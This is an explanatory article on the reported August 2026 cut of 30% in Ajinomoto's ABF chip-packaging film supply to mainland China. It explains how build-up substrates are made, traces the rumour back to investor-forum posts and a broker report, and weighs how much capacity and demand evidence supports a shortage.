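# Ajinomoto's reported 30% cut in ABF chip packaging film to China

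## What ABF is and what it does in a chip package

In August 2026 the Japanese food and chemicals company Ajinomoto reportedly told its customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) by 30%. ABF is an insulating film that separates the copper layers in the small boards beneath most server processors and AI chips. In *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, James (2026) puts Ajinomoto's market share at over 95% and notes that the move followed Chinese curbs on rare earth exports.

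ABF is Ajinomoto's trademark. Other companies make similar films, and the general term is build-up film. Trade reports often use "ABF" for any build-up film, and sometimes for the finished boards, so a headline about a shortage of "ABF capacity" could refer to the films or the boards.

### Why a chip needs a board of its own

A processor is a piece of silicon with thousands of solder bumps on one face, each roughly a tenth of a millimetre from the next. The contacts on an ordinary circuit board are about a millimetre apart, and the factories that make such boards cannot draw copper lines fine enough to reach the bumps, so something between the chip and the board has to spread the wiring out. A tenfold difference in spacing means a hundredfold difference in the area around each contact. Designers reduce the number of connections by joining many of the chip's power contacts together between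 the chip and the board, but the separate signal paths still need room to fan out and several layers of wiring to cross one another.

The package substrate provides those layers. The packaging company turns the chip face down and solders its bumps to fine pads on top of the substrate. A grid of larger solder balls on the underside then joins the substrate to the circuit board. The high-end type is therefore called a flip-chip ball grid array substrate, or FC-BGA substrate. Besides wiring, the package provides mechanical strength, protects against moisture and dirt, and removes heat, according to 片桐 (2026), *半導体の高機能化を支えるパッケージング技術の動向と課題*, a presentation from the Japanese substrate maker Shinko Electric.

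Substrates for AI chips are large. A roadmap table that the engineering society IEEE updated in 2018 assumes an area of about 750 mm² for a high-performance data-centre chip, while a substrate 80 mm square covers 6,400 mm². Fan-out accounts for part of the difference, and the other chips in the package account for the rest. 片桐's diagrams show a logic chip with four stacks of fast memory beside it, then one with six stacks, then a cluster of logic chips with eight. In such packages, a finer wiring layer called an interposer often links the chips, but the whole assembly still sits on a substrate with build-up layers.

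### How the layers go on

The substrate maker begins with a core, a stiff sheet of resin and glass cloth with copper on both faces. Workers drill holes through it, plate the holes with copper so current can pass from one face to the other, and etch the first wiring pattern. They then add further layers on top of the core, one at a time.

The first step is lamination. According to Altium's *Newer PCB Materials*, ABF is 15 to 100 µm thick (a human hair is about 70 µm) and is shipped between two plastic films, a 38 µm carrier and a 16 µm cover. The substrate maker prepares the surface of the core, dries it at 130 °C for half an hour, cuts the film to size, peels off the cover and lays the film in place. A machine then presses the film onto the core with heat, under vacuum. The resin softens and flows into the gaps between the copper lines, while the vacuum removes air that would otherwise leave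 bubbles. Further heating cures the resin by linking its molecules into a network, which hardens the film permanently.

Next a laser drills small holes, called vias, down to the copper underneath. Carbon dioxide lasers make vias of 40 to 50 µm, according to 片桐, and ultraviolet lasers reach 10 µm or 7 µm. In 2024 Mitsubishi Electric, with the University of Tokyo and Ajinomoto's subsidiary Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, presented research on holes of around 3 µm in ABF. Drilling leaves a smear of resin at the bottom of each via, and a chemical bath removes it because even a thin residue would break the connection. The bath also roughens the film's surface, which helps the copper hold.

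Then comes the copper. The older way of making a pattern is subtractive: cover the whole surface with copper and etch away whatever is not wanted. But the etchant eats sideways as well as down, so narrow lines come out ragged or vanish. Build-up film goes with a different method, the semi-additive process:

1. A chemical bath deposits a very thin seed layer of copper over the film and inside the vias.
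2. The maker covers the seed with a light-sensitive resist and opens channels in it where the wires should run.
3. Electroplating fills the channels and the vias with copper.
4. The maker strips the resist and gives the panel a brief etch, just long enough to remove the exposed seed.

Because only the seed layer has to be removed, the wires keep their shape. Porter Prize's *Winners / Selection Rationale* (2012), the citation for a Japanese business strategy award, credits the switch with reducing the minimum line width from 75 µm to 15 µm, at lower cost. Substrate makers have since made lines much narrower. 片桐 shows lines and gaps shrinking from about 10 µm to 2 µm, and the copper thinning from 15 µm to 2 µm.

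Each build-up layer consists of one film and its copper. The substrate maker adds layers to both faces of the core at once, then repeats the cycle. Working on both faces saves time and balances the stresses that would otherwise bend the board. The industry writes the layer counts as a row of numbers, so a 9-2-9 substrate, one of 片桐's examples, has nine build-up layers on each side of a two-layer core.

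### How much film one substrate takes

An 80 × 80 mm substrate with nine build-up layers on each side needs about 0.115 m² of film (18 layers × 64 cm²), roughly the area of two sheets of office paper. If the film were 30 µm thick, its volume would be about 3.5 cm³, less than a teaspoon. A million such substrates would need about 115,000 m².

A PC processor might sit on a smaller substrate, 40 × 40 mm with four layers on each side (assumed but plausible dimensions). That would need 8 × 16 cm², or 128 cm², of film, a ninth as much as the larger substrate. Counterpoint Research gives a similar ratio for substrate material in general, with one AI chip taking roughly ten times as much as a standard PC chip.

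These figures leave out waste. Substrate makers work on large panels, discard the margins when they cut the boards apart, and scrap boards with defects. Defects become more likely with each added layer. If each of the 18 layers had a 99% chance of being good, independently of the others, about 83% of boards would be good, and the film used per good board would rise from 0.115 to 0.138 m², not counting the margins. Real yields are a trade secret, but both Counterpoint Research and 片桐 cite falling yield as a problem with large AI substrates.

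### What the film consists of, and what it has to do

ABF starts as a varnish, a mixture of resins, hardeners and fillers. Ajinomoto does not disclose the recipe, but the Polymer Innovation Blog lists epoxies and cyanate esters among the resins and, based on micrographs, describes the filler content as fairly high. The epoxy and its hardener form the solid network, and the filler, fine particles of silica, limits its expansion. Unlike the core, ABF contains no glass cloth, which keeps the layers thin and the laser holes clean. However, two Ajinomoto Fine-Techno engineers, 林 and 大越, write in *薄型化する部品内蔵基板の絶縁材料* that a board without cloth is more likely to warp, so the resin itself has to be stiff.

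A data sheet from the company, Ajinomoto Fine-Techno's *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (2021), gives the main properties of four grades.

| Grade | Thermal expansion, 30–150 °C (ppm/K) | Glass transition (°C) | Dielectric constant, 5.8 GHz | Dielectric loss, 5.8 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX92 | 39 | 168 | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| GXT31 | 23 | 172 | 3.4 | 0.014 |
| GZ41 | 20 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.0074 |
| GL | 20 | 171 | 3.3 | 0.0044 |

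The dielectric constant (Dk) measures how strongly an insulator responds to an electric field, and it hardly differs between the ABF grades. A signal in a wire travels at the speed of light divided by the square root of Dk, so at a Dk of 3.3 it moves at about 55% of light speed. A higher Dk would slow signals and increase interference between neighbouring wires.

ABF grades differ greatly in dielectric loss (Df), which measures how readily the insulator turns a signal into heat. For a wire buried in the film, the loss to the insulator in decibels per metre is roughly 91 × f × √Dk × Df, where f is the frequency in gigahertz and Dk is the film's dielectric constant. Over a 4 cm wire at 28 GHz, a frequency typical of fast data links, a signal in GX92 loses about 3.3 decibels and arrives with a little under half its power. In GL it loses about 0.8 decibels and arrives with more than four fifths.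 These figures assume that Df stays at its 5.8 GHz value and ignore losses in the copper. If the film is too lossy, the chip has to use more power on every link or run its links more slowly.

Thermal expansion causes mechanical problems. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree and silicon by about 3. If GX92 could expand freely, a centimetre of it heated from 30 to 150 °C would grow about 26 µm more than the copper beside it; for GL the difference is about 4 µm. In a finished board the layers can't expand freely, so the mismatch creates stress, and repeated heating and cooling can crack a via, peel a layer or bend the whole substrate until some solder joints fail. When the Japanese glass and materials company AGC (2023) presented its own substrate material, it attributed reliability to "matching and consistent" expansion.

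Above its glass transition temperature, a cured resin turns from glassy to rubbery, loses stiffness and expands much faster as it heats. Lead-free soldering requires build-up materials to withstand 260 to 280 °C, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Build-up material* (2022), and all four grades have their transition below 200 °C. The film therefore softens during assembly, and it must do so without blistering or separating from the copper. A higher transition temperature shortens the time the film spends soft, and AGC aimed for one above 260 °C in its glass-reinforced material.

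ABF has to cover the uneven copper beneath it and still present a level surface, because the next wiring pattern is an optical image, and on a bumpy surface fine lines blur, break or run together. But the surface also needs some microscopic roughness, because plated copper grips the resin mainly by locking into tiny pits. If the surface is too smooth, the wires lift off, and if it is too rough, lines a few micrometres wide lose their sharp edges. Roughness also weakens signals. At high frequencies, current runs only in the outer skin of a wire, about 0.4 µm deep in copper at 28 GHz, and roughness makes that path longer and more resistive. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno says the key to low transmission loss is combining low Df with a smoother surface.

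Improving one property tends to worsen another. Adding silica lowers the expansion but raises Dk a little, as the step from GX92 to GXT31 shows, and a heavily filled resin flows less easily around the copper during lamination. A rival has to match all of these properties at once, which is largely why the recipe is hard to copy.

### How a seasoning company came to make it

Ajinomoto's main business was monosodium glutamate, the umami seasoning. According to its own account, *Sprinting a marathon*, the company began looking in the 1970s for uses for the co-products of seasoning manufacture and found that some had promise in resins and coatings for electronics.

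In 1991 IBM Japan announced the build-up method, which put fine wiring on a printed board instead of the ceramic substrates used at the time. The insulator was a liquid varnish that factories coated and baked one side at a time. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes the surface as too uneven for fine patterns, because the liquid followed the bumps of the copper below. The liquid also picked up dirt before it dried and left waste that needed special treatment. These problems created an opening for a dry film, which could cover both sides at once and form a flat surface.

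Accounts differ on who first proposed the film. According to Ajinomoto's history, a processor maker approached the company in 1996. The Porter Prize citation credits the idea to a circuit-board manufacturer and dates Ajinomoto's work on the insulating resin to the early 1990s. Both accounts fit a timeline in which Ajinomoto worked on resin chemistry for years, then quickly turned the resin into a film. A young researcher, Shigeo Nakamura, led the film's development. Nakamura chose a resin that needed deep refrigeration, spent weekends at a machine builder's factory testing how to laminate it, and had the film ready in four months.

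Selling it took longer. Ajinomoto was an outsider, and the leading processor maker had changed its insulation supplier with each new model in 1993, 1995 and 1997. The processor maker adopted ABF in 1999 and by 2012 had kept it for seven models in a row. According to nikhs in *ABF*, the first was the Pentium III, which would make the customer Intel. Nakamura, now Ajinomoto's chief executive, expected the product to last perhaps ten years. Electronics360's *Packaging materials may be the next AI roadblock* (2026) reports that it is still the dominant material for fine wiring layers.

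### Who buys the film, and who chooses it

Ajinomoto does a smaller part of ABF production than its market share suggests. In 2012 Ajinomoto Fine-Techno made the varnish and shipped it to a separate company that coated it into film. It produced to order, kept no large stock, and shipped the rolls refrigerated. If that is still the practice, there is little finished film in stock to offset a change in deliveries, and the need to keep it cold makes it awkward for customers to stockpile. Ajinomoto is adding capacity, with another factory due in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026).

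The direct customers for ABF are substrate makers. The Porter Prize citation names Ibiden and Shinko Electric in Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and Nan Ya in Taiwan. Fortune (2021) adds Unimicron and Kinsus, also in Taiwan. Mainland China has substrate makers too. Substrate makers sell finished substrates to chip companies or to the packaging firms that mount chips for those companies.

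Chip companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia largely decide which film substrate makers buy, though they don't buy any themselves. A substrate maker cannot change the insulator in a processor's package until the chip company has also tested and approved the new material, a process known as qualification. In the PC era, suppliers to the smaller processor makers used whatever material the largest processor maker had chosen. Wang (2026) also reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have been reserving capacity for substrates, not film, through 2028.

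A cut in film supplied to mainland customers would therefore first affect the mainland's substrate makers, and would reach Chinese chip companies only through them. A Chinese chip designer that buys its substrates in Taiwan would not be one of Ajinomoto's mainland customers.

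## What was reported in August 2026 and how well it is sourced

The clearest statement of the claim is a single sentence in 中金在线's *中泰证券：AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至* (2026), which summarises a November research report by the Chinese broker Zhongtai Securities. Zhongtai's analysts write that in August Ajinomoto notified its mainland customers of a 30% cut in supply and gave "expected insufficient capacity" (预期产能不足) as the reason. The summary does not give a source for this. The claim traces back to a stock-market forum in mid-August, where nobody named a source either.

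### The trail back to 14 August

A user of Guba, the investor forum of the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, published a one-line post at 11:13 on Friday 14 August. *日本味之素对大陆减产ABF膜30%，ABF膜的国产替代再加强莲花控股#激智科技* (神秘冷艳的西洲, 2026) said that Ajinomoto was cutting ABF production for the mainland by 30%, and that this strengthened the case for domestic replacements. The post named no source, but it tagged three stocks, including Huazheng New Material and Lotus Holdings, which both have a stake in Chinese build-up films.

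The story probably did not begin with that post, which reads like a forwarded headline. Huazheng's shares were already trading heavily. 中财网's *午评 电子布大涨;5.5G概念拉升* (2026), a market report timed at 11:40 that morning, shows the stock up by its daily limit on turnover of 1.47 billion yuan. Morning trading ends at 11:30, so the post had at most 17 minutes to affect the price. It is more likely that a rumour or the rally prompted the post. The rally may also have had nothing to do with film, since 中财网 listed Huazheng under 5.5G mobile networks, though such lists only group stocks by theme and aren't evidence of why they rose.

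Over the weekend, posts kept the 30% figure but described the cut differently. On Saturday afternoon, 择时选股顺势而为 (2026) wrote on the same forum that Japan had cut orders (砍单), a term more often used of a buyer who cancels. Within the hour, 股友0Z1119O973 (2026) wrote that Ajinomoto was reducing exports and that this plainly amounted to an export restriction. A production cut, an export restriction and a change in allocation would be three different events. A production cut lowers a company's total output, which would be strange during a boom. An export restriction is normally an act of government. A supplier changes its allocation when it sends one group of customers less film, which requires neither a production cut nor an export restriction.

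The Saturday post by 择时选股顺势而为 also put the rumoured cut next to a forecast from the broker Tianfeng Securities that Huazheng would earn 2 billion yuan the following year. The post attributed only the forecast to Tianfeng, but a hurried reader could easily think the broker had reported both.

Two market notes omitted the reported 30% cut, although it would have been a strong argument for the stocks they discussed. 中财网's *AI算力爆发驱动ABF膜量价齐升 国产替代加速* (2026), published on the same Saturday, summarised broker opinion on Chinese replacements for ABF without mentioning a cut. 中财网's *AI算力爆发加速ABF膜国产替代 华正新材验证进展超预期* (2026), published on 2 September, did the same while describing film supply as persistently tight. Timing may explain the August omission, since such notes condense research that can be days or weeks old, but it is a weaker explanation for the September one.

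The English-language press covered the subject the following week. On 18 August, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES published Li's (2026) analysis, *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, which called the film the latest "pressure point" in China's drive for self-reliance. James's story appeared on the American site Tom's Hardware a day later. James used "reportedly" in both the headline and the summary beneath it, attributing the cut to other reporting.

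### Thirty per cent of what?

Zhongtai's sentence includes a sender, a group of recipients, a percentage, a month and a reason, but not the baseline for the percentage, the start date or duration of the reported cut, the grades of film or the customers' names. The forum posts are even less specific.

The baseline matters most. Zhongtai estimates that world demand for build-up film will grow by about 31% a year from 2024 to 2028. Suppose that a mainland substrate maker's needs grow at that pace, from 100 rolls last year to 131 this year:

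- If Ajinomoto delivers 30% less than last year, the substrate maker gets 70 rolls, 47% short of its needs.
- If Ajinomoto delivers 30% less than the 131 rolls ordered for this year, the substrate maker gets about 92, only 8% fewer than last year.
- If the substrate maker expected rationing and ordered 187 rolls to be safe, a 30% cut leaves it with the 131 it wanted all along.

The phrase "a 30% cut in supply" could describe any of the three, although the first is an emergency and the last is minor.

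The effect depends just as much on how long the cut lasts. If deliveries are otherwise steady, a 30% cut lasting one quarter removes 7.5% of a year's film. A cut lasting until Ajinomoto's next factory opens in 2032 would force substrate makers to redesign their business around other materials. The start date matters too, because six months' warning would give a substrate maker time to test another film or decide which customers' orders to cut.

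It is also unclear which grades and customers the cut affects. A cut confined to low-loss grades such as GL would mainly affect substrates for fast server and AI chips, while a cut to older grades would affect cheaper substrates. "Mainland customers" could mean Chinese-owned companies or every factory on the mainland, including foreign-owned ones. If 30% is an average, one customer may have lost most of its supply and another none.

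### A shortage in one version, rare earths in the other

James describes the cut in the headline as "following" Beijing's curbs on rare earth exports. The word gives only the order of events, but most readers will suspect a reprisal. The forum user who called the cut an export restriction had interpreted it politically four days earlier. Zhongtai's analysts instead attribute the cut to capacity, and 中金在线's summary of their report does not mention rare earths.

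Zhongtai puts the reason in quotation marks, as if quoting the notice. If the quotation is accurate, it is good evidence of what Ajinomoto told its customers but weaker evidence of why it acted, because a company that wanted to retaliate quietly would give much the same reason. Both explanations could be true, since in a shortage some customers have to get less, and politics may affect which ones.

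The stated reason, "expected insufficient capacity", is also hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with what Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, had said two months before. According to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026), published on 16 June, he said the company's forecasts showed existing ABF capacity covering demand until 2030. DIGITIMES follows his statement with a qualification about faster AI demand, and on 6 August Ajinomoto raised its full-year forecast. Wang (2026), in *Ajinomoto rides advanced packaging boom as ABF demand surges*, links the increase to sales of electronic materials for AI servers and high-performance computing. If orders exceeded the company's plans over the summer, both statements could have been honest. Otherwise the quoted reason was a pretext, or a mistake by whoever passed it on.

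### What confirmation would look like

An earlier story about the same film was better sourced. In May 2026 Ajinomoto told substrate makers that it would raise ABF prices by 30% from the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*. Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed to the newspaper that they had received the notice. The Chinese accounts of the supply cut, which are forum posts and a summary of Zhongtai's report, don't quote Ajinomoto, the Japanese government or any company that received the August notice. On this evidence, the cut is unconfirmed.

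Even a confirmed letter from a supplier shows only what it intended to do, and deliveries and invoices are needed to show what happened. In June, TechNews' *味之素拒漲價 SpaceX 投資明星：AI 瓶頸交易退燒* (2026) reported in its headline that Ajinomoto was refusing to raise prices, a month after its customers had acknowledged a letter announcing an increase. Nakamura may have been referring to further increases, or the company may have withdrawn the announced one.

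The two stories share a company, a notice to customers and the figure of 30%, so the August claim could be a garbled version of the May one. That explanation is unproven, and Zhongtai's version gives a different month and reason, which counts against it. But investors do seem to have mixed up the two figures. On 28 November another Guba user, 股友650g0881L9 (2026), explained that the cut did not mean a 30% higher price, but that 30% would have no ABF to use.

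Zhongtai's report adds evidence only if the securities firm checked something for itself, for example by calling a substrate maker or seeing the notice. The summary describes no such check, and the risks it lists include out-of-date public information and distorted third-party data. The firm has a reputation to protect, and analysts often talk to the companies they cover. But if analysts would repeat a widely believed claim about as readily when it was false as when it was true, the report barely changes the odds that the claim is true.

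The financial news service 智通财经 picked up Zhongtai's sentence, and 中金在线 took it from there, so a search turns up several pages that all rely on the same unsourced sentence. Zhongtai is also not a neutral source, because it uses the cut as a main support for its argument that Chinese-made films now have an opportunity. In one heading it even warns that ABF supply may stop altogether (或断供), which goes well beyond a 30% cut.

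By late November, Zhongtai and 股友650g0881L9 were both still reporting a 30% cut, and neither said it had deepened, eased or ended. They also didn't mention any of the effects that three months of smaller deliveries ought to produce, such as a substrate maker's lost output or a delayed chip.

### Where the 95% and the 5% come from

Reports of the cut also give two figures, a market share of over 95% for Ajinomoto and a self-sufficiency rate in build-up film of below 5% for mainland China. James cited both in August, and Zhongtai cited both in November.

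The first figure was in circulation before the Tom's Hardware story. 中财网's note of 15 August attributes it only to "data" (数据显示), and Zhongtai gives no source. Neither specifies the year, or whether the share is of film area or of revenue. The other numbers in 中财网's note don't help to check it. They put the revenue of Ajinomoto's "related business" at 16.8 billion yuan and the global ABF market in 2024 at about 4.1 billion, so either the "related business" includes much besides film or one of the numbers is wrong.

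The 95% figure sometimes refers to the share of substrates that contain ABF rather than Ajinomoto's share of film. *Ajinomoto Fine-Techno*, an undated entry in the supply-chain database PolicyRisk, reports that ABF is in about 95% of the world's CPU and GPU substrates. The two shares can differ widely because a large AI substrate can take nine times as much film as a small PC one. In an extreme case, with ABF in 95 small substrates and rival films in five large ones, Ajinomoto would have only 68% of the film by area.

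Ajinomoto clearly dominates the market, whether its share is 90% or 97%. Zhongtai names only one rival that ships a comparable film at scale, Sekisui Chemical of Japan, so the exact share makes little difference to a mainland substrate maker looking for another supplier.

The 5% self-sufficiency rate is less well sourced. Zhongtai cites no source for it and could not have originated it, since James had published it three months earlier. The figure also looks like the result of subtracting Ajinomoto's 95% share from 100%, which would be a mistake because that share is of the world market, while the self-sufficiency rate covers only mainland demand. If the mainland used a tenth of the world's film, and Chinese companies made all of the 5% that Ajinomoto did not, they could in principle cover half of mainland demand.

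There is some separate evidence for a low self-sufficiency rate. According to Zhongtai, the most advanced Chinese films, from Huazheng and a subsidiary of Lotus Holdings, have only reached small-batch supply, and several others are still at the sample stage. This is consistent with a rate in the low single digits but is not a direct measurement of it.

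## The case that Ajinomoto is rationing a film in short supply

In Zhongtai's version of the August notice, Ajinomoto said it was sending less film to the mainland because it was short of capacity. Considerable evidence supports this. Ajinomoto's electronic materials sales, mostly ABF, grew by 31% in the year to March 2026, when the company had planned for growth above 10%. Its production lines were reportedly almost full by the second quarter, and its next factory will not open until 2032. The main evidence against a shortage is that Ajinomoto's chief executive said in June that the company could meet demand until 2030.

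### Why AI chips need so much more film

The industry's film use depends on the number of chips, the area of each substrate and the number of build-up layers. All three are rising, and their effects multiply. Zhongtai's analysts calculate the effect of area and layers from the substrate maker Ibiden's expected product specifications, 中金在线 reports. A leading substrate measured 80 × 80 mm in 2025, with nine build-up layers on each side of the core. Ibiden expects it to measure 110 × 110 mm in 2028, with twelve layers on each side.

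- The area grows from 6,400 to 12,100 mm², or 1.89 times.
- The layers grow from nine to twelve a side, or 1.33 times.
- The film in each substrate therefore grows 1.89 × 1.33 = 2.52 times.

That raises the amount of film in one substrate from about 0.115 m² to 0.29 m², not counting waste. Ibiden also expects substrates more than 130 mm square after 2030. With 14 layers a side, these would need over four times as much film as the 2025 substrate.

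Zhongtai forecasts that world demand for build-up film will rise from 14.17 million m² in 2024 to 41.24 million in 2028, and that the share going to AI will rise from 30% to 68%. On those figures, AI would account for about 88% of the growth.

| Film demand (million m²) | 2024 | 2028 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related uses | 4.3 | 28.0 | 6.6 times |
| Everything else | 9.9 | 13.2 | 1.3 times |
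| Total | 14.2 | 41.2 | 2.9 times |

AI accounts for almost nine-tenths of the extra film, so the forecast depends mostly on its assumptions about AI, which don't look excessive. If the average AI substrate needs 2.52 times as much film, the number of AI substrates would have to grow 2.6 times in four years, or about 27% a year. At an investor briefing on ABF, Ajinomoto used a forecast that the logic chip market would grow 37% in 2026 and 27% in 2027, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). Those percentages probably measure revenue, not the number of chips, so the comparison is rough.

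Individual products show the same trend. Palliser Capital, a London investment firm that owns Ajinomoto shares, compared chip substrates in *味の素の価値の最大化* (2026), a presentation arguing that the shares are too cheap. It lists the substrate of an Intel PC processor at 42.5 × 37.5 mm with 10 layers, that of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip at 80 × 75 mm with 14, and that of the upcoming Rubin Ultra at 155 × 75 mm with 18. If film use scales with area times layers, Blackwell takes about five times as much film as the PC processor and Rubin Ultra about thirteen times as much. Palliser's 14 layers for Blackwell don't match the 18 in Ibiden's specification for 2025, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

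Large substrates also waste more film. Substrate makers laminate a whole panel at a time, so each layer takes the same amount of film however many substrates they cut from the panel. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) reports a calculation by the Korean broker Meritz Securities that a 515 × 515 mm panel yields 270 substrates of 830 mm² but only 20 of 10,000 mm². The larger substrate has 12 times the area but takes 13.5 times the film, because big rectangles leave more of the panel unused. Defects waste film too. Palliser puts the yield of large, many-layered substrates at about 80%, so each good one takes as much film as about 1.25 substrates.

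Zhongtai and Meritz are brokers and Palliser is a shareholder, so all three have an interest in saying that demand is booming. Ajinomoto's own figures are better evidence, and they also point to booming demand. Servers and network equipment accounted for 40% of its ABF in the 2017 financial year and 70% in 2025, while the share of PCs fell from 45% to 20%. TrendForce reports that the electronic materials business had sales of ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026, and that its profit rose by 35% to ¥54.6 billion. Ajinomoto raised its forecast for the current year in August, and Quartr lists another increase after the first half.

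Sales in yen have grown faster than the amount of film sold, though, because customers have been moving to more expensive grades. A 31% rise in sales could mean 20% more film at a higher average price. Zhongtai also forecasts 31% annual growth in film area, but the matching figure is a coincidence.

### Factories planned for slower growth

Ajinomoto makes ABF at two plants in Japan, one in Kawasaki and one in Gunma Prefecture. According to TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025), it had spent ¥25 billion on expansion over two years and planned to spend at least as much again by 2030 to raise capacity by 50%. TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material* quotes an interview in which the chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said the company would invest this "as demand increases". Quartr gives a lower total, ¥25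 billion from 2023 to 2030, perhaps because its summary merges the two rounds.

The plan made sense for the growth that Ajinomoto expected at the time. Growth of 10% a year for five years compounds to 61%, and if part of that came from more expensive grades, 50% more film would be roughly enough.

The same expansion looks far too small if Zhongtai's forecast is right. The forecast implies demand of about 18.5 million m² in 2025. If the plants were exactly full that year, expanding them by half would raise capacity to 27.8 million m². Demand would pass that level in 2027, and in 2028 the plants could supply only two-thirds of demand, even if Ajinomoto finished the expansion two years early.

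But the plants may not have been full in 2025. Palliser's presentation shows sales of electronic materials falling from ¥70 billion to ¥61 billion in the year to March 2024, which probably left some lines idle. A new plant in Gunma also started up in 2025. If the plants were running at two-thirds of capacity that year, the planned expansion would be enough to meet Zhongtai's forecast of 2028 demand.

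More recent reports suggest that any spare capacity has gone. Song reports that the ABF lines were running at virtually full capacity in the second quarter of 2026. In March Palliser wrote that the time between order and delivery had doubled, and by November Zhongtai put it at more than six months, with some of Ajinomoto's capacity committed until 2027. Full lines would lengthen delivery times, but so could customers ordering early because they fear a shortage, even if nobody is using more film.

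Ajinomoto's planned third ABF plant will come too late to help customers who are short of film in 2026, even if it opens ahead of schedule. The company is paying about ¥1.2 billion for land in Kani, in Gifu Prefecture, and plans to start building there in 2028 and open the plant in 2032. Nakamura said the company could bring the date forward if customers needed it, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site.

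Ajinomoto has the money to expand. The next round will cost ¥25 billion, less than half of one year's profit from electronic materials. Its caution is more plausibly due to the 13% fall in sales in the year to March 2024, which gave it reason to wait for firm orders before building.

### The chief executive's statement in June

Nakamura's statement that Ajinomoto could meet demand until 2030 is the best evidence against a shortage. He made it in mid-June, late in the quarter when the lines were reportedly full and two months before the reported cut.

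The published accounts of what he said about capacity differ. DIGITIMES reports him saying that current capacity is enough until 2030. Digital Today reports that the company's outlook suggests it can respond to demand until 2030, with more uncertainty after that if AI demand rises faster than expected. "Current capacity" means the lines that exist now, while "can respond" could include everything Ajinomoto plans to add before 2030.

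On the first version, Ajinomoto must have had a lot of spare capacity. If it expected demand to grow by 10% a year, lines that could cover 2030 could have made 46% more film than customers needed in 2026. On the second version, it needed no spare capacity, only a plan to expand as fast as demand grew. Some people in the trade were less relaxed than Nakamura. That same week, *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* (Wang, 2026) described the film as a "pressure point" for advanced packaging.

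Ajinomoto may have underestimated demand. It raised its sales forecast about a week before the first reports of the cut. If supply was only just keeping pace with demand, a modest jump in orders would have caused a shortage. But if Ajinomoto had 46% to spare, orders would have had to rise by almost half in two months to cause one. This explanation therefore fits Digital Today's version of the statement but hardly fits DIGITIMES's version.

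A company whose lines are full can raise its sales forecast, as Ajinomoto did, only if it expects to make more film, sell more expensive grades or charge more. None of these involves making less film in total, so if mainland customers did get 30% less, other customers probably got more.

Ajinomoto might have had enough film overall but too little of the low-loss grades for AI chips. Palliser calls one of these, GL, the de facto standard for AI processors. If each production line can make any grade, Ajinomoto can cover a GL shortage by switching lines to GL and making less of the rest. All grades would then be in short supply, and the June statement would have been wrong. If the lines are specialised, GL could run short while older grades remained plentiful, but Ajinomoto would then have no reason to cut the older grades. A shortage confined to GL would explain the reported cut only if mainland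 customers were buying a lot of GL.

According to Quartr's summary of the investor briefing, Ajinomoto can raise output by going from one shift to several. A line that runs for one eight-hour shift can be full during that shift and still stand idle for the other 16 hours of the day. Song's sources, who said the lines were full, and Nakamura, who said the capacity was there, could therefore both be right.

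A second shift would double Ajinomoto's output, and the planned 50% expansion would bring it to three times the present level, from 18.5 million m² in 2025 to 55.5 million. If the 31% annual growth that Zhongtai forecasts continued beyond 2028, demand would reach about 54 million m² in 2029 and pass 70 million in 2030. Extra shifts could therefore put off a shortage until about 2030, even on a much steeper forecast than Ajinomoto's own.

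However, extra shifts making varnish won't produce more film if the outside companies that turn it into film already work around the clock. Raw materials could also limit output. In June Nakamura had seen no direct effect from the tensions in the Middle East, but Digital Today mentions a continuing risk of shortages in resin ingredients and fillers.

Film demand is also limited by how much film substrate makers can laminate, which Zhongtai's forecast may not account for. Nakamura thought substrate production might prove to be the real bottleneck. Substrates were scarce, and in July Wang (2026) reported in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* that the pressure would last through 2028. While substrate production is the tightest point in the chain, film purchases stay below what chip demand alone would suggest. As substrate makers add capacity, the pressure shifts back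 to film supply. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for example, plans to invest about $1.2 billion more in its Vietnamese subsidiary to make more FC-BGA substrates, according to Song.

The explanation about shifts fits the evidence best, but it makes a long shortage less likely. Hiring and training a second crew takes months, whereas the Gifu plant is six years away. If the cut is real and Nakamura was right in June, the cut should be temporary. Zhongtai's forecast of a rigid gap until 2032 can be right only if Nakamura was badly wrong.

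### Whether the price went up

Ajinomoto could also have dealt with a shortage by charging more, and the reports about its prices seem to contradict one another.

Palliser began the public argument on 31 March, when it called Ajinomoto "The Most Under‑Monetised AI Infrastructure Monopoly" and urged the company to raise the price of ABF by more than 30%. By its estimate, ABF makes up about a tenth of the cost of a substrate and less than 0.1% of the price of an AI processor, so chip companies would barely notice the increase. Among makers of other substrate materials, Resonac had already raised the price of its copper-clad laminates by 30% from 1 March, and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical planned a similar increase from 1 April. Palliser stands to gain from a higher share price, and says in its disclaimer that readers should not regard the document as neutral.

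DIGITIMES reported on 13 May that Ajinomoto had given notice of a 30% price increase. Nakamura appeared to deny this in a Wall Street Journal interview on 12 June, saying that the company had not raised prices and would not do so just because it could, according to the Korean news service Newspim (2026). He reasoned that when something becomes too expensive, people find ways to do without it.

The dates resolve most of the contradiction. The increase was not due until the third quarter, which began on 1 July, so on 12 June Ajinomoto could truthfully say that it had not raised prices, even if it had already notified customers of the increase. Its promise not to raise prices "just because it could" also does not rule out an increase for other reasons, such as higher costs or a better product. In June Nakamura acknowledged that some solvents were getting more expensive and that ABF prices could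 rise as the film became more advanced.

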